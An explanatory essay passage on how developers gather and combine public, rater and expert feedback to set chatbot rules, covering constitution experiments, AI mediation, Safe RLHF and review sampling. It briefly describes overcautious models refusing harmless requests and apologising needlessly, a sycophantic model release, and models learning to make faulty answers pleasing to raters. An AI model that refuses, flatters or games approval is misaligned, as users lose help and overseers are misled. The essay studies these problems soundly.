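The constitution also doesn't rank its principles. One is that answers should be clear and concise, and another is that the model should avoid giving information unless it is highly confident that the information is valid. The two conflict when the customer asks about ibuprofen, because the shortest answer leaves out the question that determines whether that answer is safe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that people would have to settle them in practice.

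#### How the model changed

The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small.

Paid raters also compared the models in conversation and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 Elo points on harm, so one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model was less harmful.

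The replies themselves differed more noticeably:

| Request | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | Explains at length why scientists accept that it was real | Refuses to answer |
| Should we legalise murder? | Says that it can't recommend this | Refuses to discuss the subject |
| A complaint about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line | Suggests giving the shopper the benefit of the doubt | Declines to judge someone else's shopping |

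Huang and colleagues wrote these requests to bring out differences between the models, so the gap on them is larger than usual. The pattern reversed on political opinion questions, where the public's model declined to answer more often, presumably because of its principles about impartiality.

The researchers didn't directly measure whether either model follows each rule in its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained this way. Some failures are likely because the researchers used the same set of requests to train both models. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests. If no request comes from a person with a disability, for example, the grading model has little occasion to reward answers that adapt to people with disabilities.

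The first versions of both models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful replies. Anthropic corrected this by reducing the weight on harmlessness. The public had no part in choosing that weight, although it affects how the chatbot behaves in every conversation.

Participants in what Anthropic calls an "online deliberation process" mostly voted. They could read other people's statements and add new ones, but they couldn't reply to a statement, ask its author for reasons or work out a compromise. They also saw no examples of the chatbot's behaviour, so someone who voted for "objective" answers couldn't see what that would mean in a difficult case. Huang and colleagues suggest that real discussion could yield "a more reflective public voice".

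### The Habermas Machine

An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to an exchange of reasons, although its participants never spoke to one another either. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that mediates between the members of a small group. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The 5,734 participants, all living in the UK, considered questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

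A group of about five people spent some 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted from each person's opinion how she would rank the drafts. The system combined these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the winners.
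4. Participants ranked the winning drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the one that came first.
5. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group voted again.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length (126 words on average, against 105). The mediators were amateurs, and professionals might have done better. Separate raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

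When participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one, they preferred the revised one in about two-thirds of cases. They might have done so to reward their own extra effort, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised drafts ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher than those that ignored them.

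#### Did people come to agree?

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80 − 20) and a three-to-two split scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every fifth group. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first round of experiments.

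In a control experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and agreement didn't change, so reading other people's reasons was not enough to increase it. The AI may not have been essential, though, because the researchers found a similar convergence in an exploratory analysis of the groups where the human mediator's statement had won.

In groups that began divided, the original majority grew in about 30% of cases and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. People in the minority made up 29% of these groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of 36% in the revised statements.

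Tessler and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit changed little. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses and no time for fact-finding. The system doesn't check facts either, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a well-written but mistaken statement.

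The researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, a reward signal much like a thumbs-up. They checked whether bias in the statements had shifted people's views and found no significant effect, but the assembly was small. A company that used its own model to mediate a panel about that model's rules would also have a conflict of interest, which wasn't an issue when the topic was the voting age. The experiments show that mediation can help a small group agree, but nobody in them discussed how an AI system should behave, so they don't show whether a group could write a usable rule for a chatbot.

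### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In August 2025 OpenAI compared the public's views with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request they ranked four possible answers, explained their choice, scored the answers against prepared criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

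OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Model Spec and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would have matched people's about 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the model, because its earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

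To find rules that would close the gaps, OpenAI had both a researcher and a model read people's explanations and propose changes. The researcher, but not the model, noticed for example that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not adopt two things participants wanted, political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. It explains that participants had judged single conversations and hadn't considered wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation, children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

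That is a fair criticism of the survey as a way of making rules, but it is also the strongest reason to let people deliberate. Participants hadn't weighed these risks because nobody had raised them. OpenAI could have presented its concerns to a panel, listened to the reply and asked for a recommendation. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misinterpreted them. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, though, OpenAI's survey was meant to change the rules for models already in public use. In the later post *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

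### Who is invited, and who writes the questions

The organisers of a public process decide who can take part. Anthropic's screening questions left out people who didn't follow news about AI, even though chatbots affect them as well. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. They say that participants in a pilot without the filter submitted statements that made no sense. They recommend first teaching communities with little experience of AI about it. OpenAI required participants to read English, and it describes its sample as diverse but small.

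A representative sample can also miss the people with the most at stake. If one customer in 100 takes a blood thinner, a random panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The pharmacy would have to invite some on purpose, which would make the panel less representative but probably better informed.

Organisers also decide what counts as a relevant contribution. The Collective Intelligence Project removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 couldn't report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so the statement would be relevant today. OpenAI chose the requests and wrote the competing answers, although participants could add their own criteria.

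Huang and colleagues reply that their 21 starting statements probably made little difference among 275, and that they published their data and decisions so that others could criticise them. This doesn't remove the organisers' influence, but it lets outsiders rerun the selection with a different cut-off, which isn't possible with a company's private instructions to raters.

### Time and cost

In the early 2000s, Americans began to question the formula for allocating donated kidneys, which took account of patients' waiting time and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* recounts how patients, doctors and advocates debated it through many rounds of consultation and produced a new formula that weighs ten factors and won wide praise. The process took 20 years, whereas OpenAI released five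 major updates to GPT-4o within one year.

Rules don't need to change as often as models, since one rule can outlast many model updates. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it had no test for whether the model broke that rule. A panel that met once a year could keep a set of principles current, while staff, experts and users looked for violations between meetings.

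AI mediation might also make deliberation faster and easier to scale. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests a way to include larger groups. A thousand people could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage. But a view held by two people in every ten could drop out at each table, and no later stage would recover it. According to the essay, statements written to please very large groups may also be short and bland.

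Others doubt that efficiency is the right goal. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. People who argue face to face may come to trust one another, and seeing how the group reached a decision may help them accept it even if they opposed it. Sending private messages to a machine spares them embarrassment and social pressure but builds less of that trust.

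### Is the company bound by the result?

Neither company promised to adopt the public's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on public input as an experiment and went on using a constitution that its staff controlled. But according to the documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic did add a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. OpenAI accepted some proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says that proposals are less likely to be accepted the closer they come to its most basic rules.

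Companies have reasons to make the final decision themselves, since they are responsible for the harm their products do and a panel may recommend something illegal or impossible. Participants in OpenAI's survey had judged answers one at a time, so turning their rankings directly into policy would have been reckless. But a company that can reject any recommendation may adopt the convenient ones and cite the public's support for them. Companies can guard against this by committing in advance to respond publicly to every recommendation and explain each refusal. OpenAI did explain its refusals, but it hadn't asked participants for recommendations.

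### Should everyone get the same system?

Consensus may not be worth having if it hides a real conflict. Tessler and colleagues reply that people who disagree can endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This works for a document about the voting age, but an assistant has to act. When the customer asks about ibuprofen, a fair description of both sides doesn't settle whether the assistant should first ask what other medicines she takes.

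Another answer is to let systems differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to preserve disagreement. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give different answers in the proportions that a population would. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to decide how to combine conflicting opinions, and also considers having several AIs instead of one. OpenAI says no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everybody. It already lets users adjust ChatGPT's personality and suggests it might one day offer several defaults.

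Varying an assistant's answers to reflect different preferences suits matters of taste. People who want blunt comments on their poems can have them without affecting anyone else's, so a company that offers both styles doesn't need a vote to choose between them. This works less well for a pharmacy assistant. If 60% of customers wanted it to ask what other medicines they take, an assistant that copied those proportions would ask only 60% of the time, and about four in ten people on warfarin would, by chance, get the dangerous answer without being asked.

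Individual choice also fails when it affects someone else. A user might choose an assistant that always takes her side in a quarrel, which would harm her sister too. OpenAI gave a similar reason for refusing tailored political content, which was that manipulation at scale harms more people than the one who asked for it. Somebody therefore has to decide which choices to leave to the user, and a public panel could reasonably do that. The pharmacy's panel might decide that customers can refuse to answer questions about their medicines, but that the assistant must then send them to a pharmacist instead of recommending ibuprofen.

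## How can several kinds of feedback be used together?

The pharmacy's panel has ruled that customers who won't list their medicines must go to a pharmacist. The company also has customers' ratings, raters' comparisons and a pharmacist's marks, which won't always favour the same answer. Customers may well prefer the quick recommendation that the panel's rule forbids. The company must decide how to combine these judgements when it trains the assistant and when it chooses which version to release.

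### Adding the scores together

The simplest method gives each kind of feedback a weight and adds the results. Its weakness is that a high score on one kind can outweigh a low score on another, which is how the charming answer P came out ahead of the more accurate answer Q.

In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour, creativity and ethics. They trained two language models using scores that all came from a larger one. Another model, GPT-5-chat, then marked the trained models on 16 tests, ranging from spotting fake reviews to answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows the average marks out of 100.

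| What training rewarded | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| One score from 1 to 5 covering all 15 criteria | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| The sum of 15 separate scores with equal weights | 39.2 | 56.7 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |

STAGE begins with one criterion. It adds another when recent scores have settled or a time limit runs out, and it never drops an earlier one. For each answer, it also gives more weight to the criteria on which that answer did worst:

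weight of a criterion ∝ exp(1 − score), with scores between 0 and 1

If an answer scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for tone, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.33, and the total is 0.43, compared with 0.55 under equal weights. The good tone still makes up for some of the inaccuracy, because no criterion can count more than 2.7 times as much as another.

Splitting quality into 15 scores didn't help by itself, since adding them up with equal weights did no better than asking for a single score. STAGE did better than the single score, but on the smaller model its whole lead came from two tests based on OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests. It scored 63.9 on harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 5.5 for the single score. It averaged 40.3 on the other 14 tests, slightly below the single score's 40.7. On the larger model, it was about one point ahead on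 those 14. The gain matters because over-cautious refusals are a problem, but it doesn't show that STAGE balances the 15 criteria better in general. Each result also comes from a single run, and no person judged the answers.

Tong and colleagues also trained the models on one criterion at a time, without keeping the earlier ones. The smaller model's average fell below 7, far worse than before training. The researchers had adapted this method to fit their data, which may have made it look worse than it is. Still, a company that trains for safety and then for friendliness shouldn't assume the safety will last.

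### A minimum that other scores can't outweigh

If the developer requires an accuracy of at least 6 out of 10, answer P fails whatever the weights, because it scored 4. Answer Q passes because it scored 7. Pleasantness then matters only in choosing among the answers that pass.

Ordinary comparison labels can't supply such a minimum, because they show only which answer is better. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked crowdworkers for more:

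1. The crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. They ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second.
3. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a second network, the cost model, in which zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful.
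4. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

The safety labels give the cost model a fixed point that a reward model lacks. In the cost model's training formula, an answer with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance of being labelled harmful, while a cost of 2 corresponds to 88% and a cost of −2 to 12%. An answer's cost is therefore meaningful without a second answer for comparison.

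Step 4 works by maximising

reward − λ × cost

and changing λ as training proceeds. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is under the limit, λ falls. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight that keeps the model within it.

After three rounds of this, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the trained model more helpful than the original, a small model named Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4. Every conversation was a single request and answer.

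#### Safe answers can pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer rather than the average cost. They gave this up because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all the answers a model might give. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same difficulty.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on average harm can let harmful answers through. If a model gives one answer with a harm score of −10 and another with a score of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although the second answer is harmful. At the pharmacy, a very cautious reply about sun cream could offset a dangerous one about ibuprofen.

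Their remedy is to set the cost of every safe answer to zero, so that safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, and the model fails. They trained Alpaca-7B this way and compared it with the version trained with Dai and colleagues' method.

| Share of answers judged safe | By the cost model used in training | By GPT-4, mostly on other requests |
|---|---|---|
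| Before training | 44% | 24% |
| Limit on the average cost | 91% | 51% |
| No credit for safe answers | 96% | 72% |

The stricter method was better by both measures, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues also capped the penalty for harm to keep training stable, so a large enough gain in helpfulness could outweigh the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a statistical test that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing, without retraining it. Both methods rely on the cost model, so if the people who labelled its training data knew nothing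 about warfarin, the advice to take ibuprofen would count as safe, and a statistical guarantee would only make the company more confident in that mistake.

A rule that must never be broken is safer when a program outside the model enforces it, like the one that blocks forbidden repairs in the data centres. Dai and colleagues also recommend checks before and after the model answers. The pharmacy's website could hold back any reply that names ibuprofen until the customer has said what other medicines she takes. A program can search for the name of a medicine, but it can't easily detect misleading reassurance, so the company still needs to train the assistant to avoid it.

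The company must also decide how high to set the minimum accuracy. At 8, Q would fail too, and the assistant could only refuse to answer or send the customer to somebody else. Experts can estimate how many wrong answers a higher minimum would prevent and how many extra refusals it would cause, but the panel is better placed to judge how many refusals are worth accepting.

### One reward model for each source

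Several answers may meet the minimum, and different people may prefer different ones. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sources of feedback separate for as long as possible. In its example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot put an object in the right place, but it takes an expert to judge whether the robot's grip will cause wear over the years. Pooling their judgements would dilute the expert's.

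LEMUR trains a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then trains several versions of the robot, each with a different balance between the teachers, and lets people choose among them. The pharmacy could do the same with six assistants, ranging from one that gives nearly all the weight to customers to one that gives nearly all of it to pharmacists. Its staff could then read each one's answer to the ibuprofen question before choosing a balance, which is easier than deciding in the abstract whether safety should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

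Adikari and colleagues tested ways to combine comparisons from teachers with different goals, using programs as the teachers in simulations of robots and a lunar lander. In one task, the first teacher favored running fast and the second favored saving energy. Robots made almost no progress when trained on either a single reward model for all the comparisons or the average of separate reward models.

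That comparison favors LEMUR because the researchers judged each method by the version that suited each teacher best. LEMUR's six versions could satisfy two teachers with two different robots, while the other methods had to satisfy both with one. A fairer baseline also produced six versions but pooled the comparisons. Against that baseline, LEMUR was clearly ahead in one task out of four and about level in the others on a standard measure of how good and how varied the versions were. In a small trial with people, the researchers acted as the teachers. None of the experiments involved a chatbot.

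### Keeping the raters' disagreement

LEMUR requires a record of who made each judgement. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't, provided that several people judged each pair of answers. They look for a small set of weighted reward models that matches the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

The method adds one reward model at a time. If 60% of people prefer A to B and the first model scores A higher, that model alone implies that everybody prefers A, which overstates the share by 40 percentage points. The second model trains on that error and scores B above A. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 then reproduces the 60/40 split. Each further model trains on the remaining errors across all the pairs.

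On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits on new requests better than any single model that always backs one side could. The improvement levelled off at about six models. An ordinary reward model can also represent a 60–40 split by the gap between its scores, but training a chatbot hard on those scores nearly eliminates the minority's answer. Halpern and colleagues trained only reward models, so they haven't shown how well a set of chatbots would preserve the split.

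One of the reward models might represent a view that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop the models that disagree most with the rest and lose only a little accuracy. But this could also remove a model that reflects the needs of the few customers who take blood thinners, so the company shouldn't rely on the set of reward models to protect those customers. It can apply the pharmacist's minimum first and use the set only to decide matters such as tone and length.

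When a developer doesn't know which goals conflict, Drago and colleagues' verdict of "incomparable" could help to find out. But they note that people may also be unable to choose because the request is ambiguous or information is missing. A pharmacist who can't choose between two replies may just need to see the prescription list, so staff should ask her why she can't choose before they treat her answer as evidence of a conflict.

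### A veto at launch

A model can do well on every reward signal and still be unfit to release. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test results. A veto turns such concerns into a minimum standard that the whole model must meet, however much it increases daily users.

If any single tester can stop a launch, many good models will be held up. Suppose ten people test each version independently, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound model and a 40% chance of noticing a serious fault in a bad one.

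| Objections needed to stop the launch | Sound models stopped | Faulty models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 99% |
| Two | 9% | 95% |

Requiring two objections removes most false alarms and misses few faults. The figures are invented and depend on the testers working separately. If they discuss the model in a chat channel first, the second objection may only repeat the first. Testers should therefore write down their concerns before they see each other's or the A/B test results.

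A veto can be temporary, pausing the launch while somebody investigates the examples that worried the testers. If the company then wants to go ahead, a named manager should have to explain in writing why the concern was mistaken or the risk acceptable, because otherwise the company could treat the veto as advice.

### How to spend 400 expert reviews

Pharmacist feedback is the scarcest kind, so the more plentiful signals are most useful for choosing which answers pharmacists should read. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month, 500 of them are faulty, and the pharmacists can read 400.

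If they read 400 answers at random, they will find about two faulty ones, with a 13% chance of finding none. The company can find more faults by using flags such as thumbs-down ratings, rephrased requests, failed lookups and warnings from an LLM judge. Suppose the flags pick out 2,000 answers, including 300 of the 500 faulty ones.

| Where the 400 reviews go | Faults found on average |
|---|---|
| All answers, at random | 2 |
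| Flagged answers only | 60 |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged | 30 + 0.4 |

If the company reads only flagged answers, it finds the most faults but learns nothing about the other 200 faulty answers among the 98,000 that nobody flagged. Those 200 probably include the replies that pleased customers but were wrong.

The half of the review budget used on flagged answers is for fixing faults. Thirty faulty answers are enough to show recurring causes, and the pharmacists can write corrections for them. If they choose the 200 at random from the 2,000 flagged answers instead of starting with the angriest complaints, the company can also estimate how many flagged answers are faulty. Thirty faults in 200 is 15%, or about 300 among all 2,000.

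The pharmacists read the unflagged half to check the flags, but one month's reading is a poor check because there is a two in three chance that they find no faults. Finding none in 200 answers would rule out only totals above about 1,500 hidden faults, at the usual 95% confidence. Finding one would suggest a total of 490, when the true number is 200. The pharmacists would have to read about 1,470 unflagged answers to expect three faults. That would take more than seven months at this rate, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

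The company can find hidden faults faster by focusing its reviews where a fault would do the most harm. If 5,000 of the unflagged answers concern medicines and contain 150 of the 200 hidden faults, then 150 reviews there would find four or five. The other 50 reviews should still cover the remaining answers, because the company chose to focus on medicines based on dangers it already knew about.

Even a single fault among the unflagged answers is worth investigating. If the cause is a lookup that returned an empty list, for example, an engineer can add a flag for empty lists and find similar cases in the logs.

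### Checking the feedback itself

If the company keeps the verdicts on randomly chosen answers out of training, it can also use them to test the model. A model trained on a set of judgements will tend to score well on them, whether or not it has improved. Such scores can be much higher than those from a separate judge. In Peng and colleagues' results, the cost model used in training judged 96% of answers safe and GPT-4 only 72%, although the requests also differed.

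Using a different judge helps only if it has different blind spots. Tong and colleagues scored their models with GPT-5-chat and again with the language model that had supplied the training scores, and the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly (0.998). The scores may be right, or the two language models may share tastes. Only people's judgements or a record of what happened afterwards could show which.

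In Dai and colleagues' study, researchers re-examined a tenth of the crowdworkers' labels. They approved at least 90% when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but under 80% when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when the questions were separate (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, against 62% overall). Vague questions can therefore lower approval and agreement even when raters are careful.

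The cost model needed checking too. It correctly predicted 96% of the safety labels it hadn't trained on in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after staff had begun adding requests designed to provoke harmful answers. With a 15% error rate, a minimum standard that relies on the model will let some harmful answers through and block some good ones.

Small groups of raters can also mislead. If 60% of all customers prefer answer A and the company asks four of them, the share it observes will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. The raters may then disagree with the reward model just because there are so few of them. The company should use larger groups for the pairs it keeps for testing, even if it can't afford them in training.

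#### When approval is evidence of quality

The company can find out how far to trust customers' ratings by having pharmacists review some rated answers without seeing the ratings. Suppose half the answers in each sample are sound, and the results are as follows.

| Subject | Sound answers with a thumbs-up | Faulty answers with a thumbs-up | Chance that an approved answer is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
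| Opening hours | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Painkillers | 90% | 85% | 51% |

Customers find out that an answer about opening hours was wrong when they arrive at a closed shop, so their approval of these answers is good evidence of accuracy, and the company can reasonably train on it. Their approval of advice on painkillers is hardly better than chance at indicating accuracy. An overall average would hide this difference. Ratings of the painkiller advice may still show whether it was easy to follow, so the company could use them to choose between two answers that the pharmacist has already approved.

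The relationship between approval and the pharmacists' verdicts can change during training, because the model may learn to make faulty answers more pleasing. The company should therefore repeat the comparison with every major version. If approval rises while the verdicts stay the same or get worse, it should stop training on approval until somebody has read the conversations and found out why.

The pharmacists' verdicts also become a less reliable measure of quality when they are reused to choose between versions. Suppose the company compares 20 versions of the assistant on the same 400 reviewed questions, and each version really gives sound answers 90% of the time. The best score will typically be about 93% by chance alone. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it will overstate the quality by nearly three points. It can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose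 a version and a fresh set, not used in any earlier decision, to measure it.
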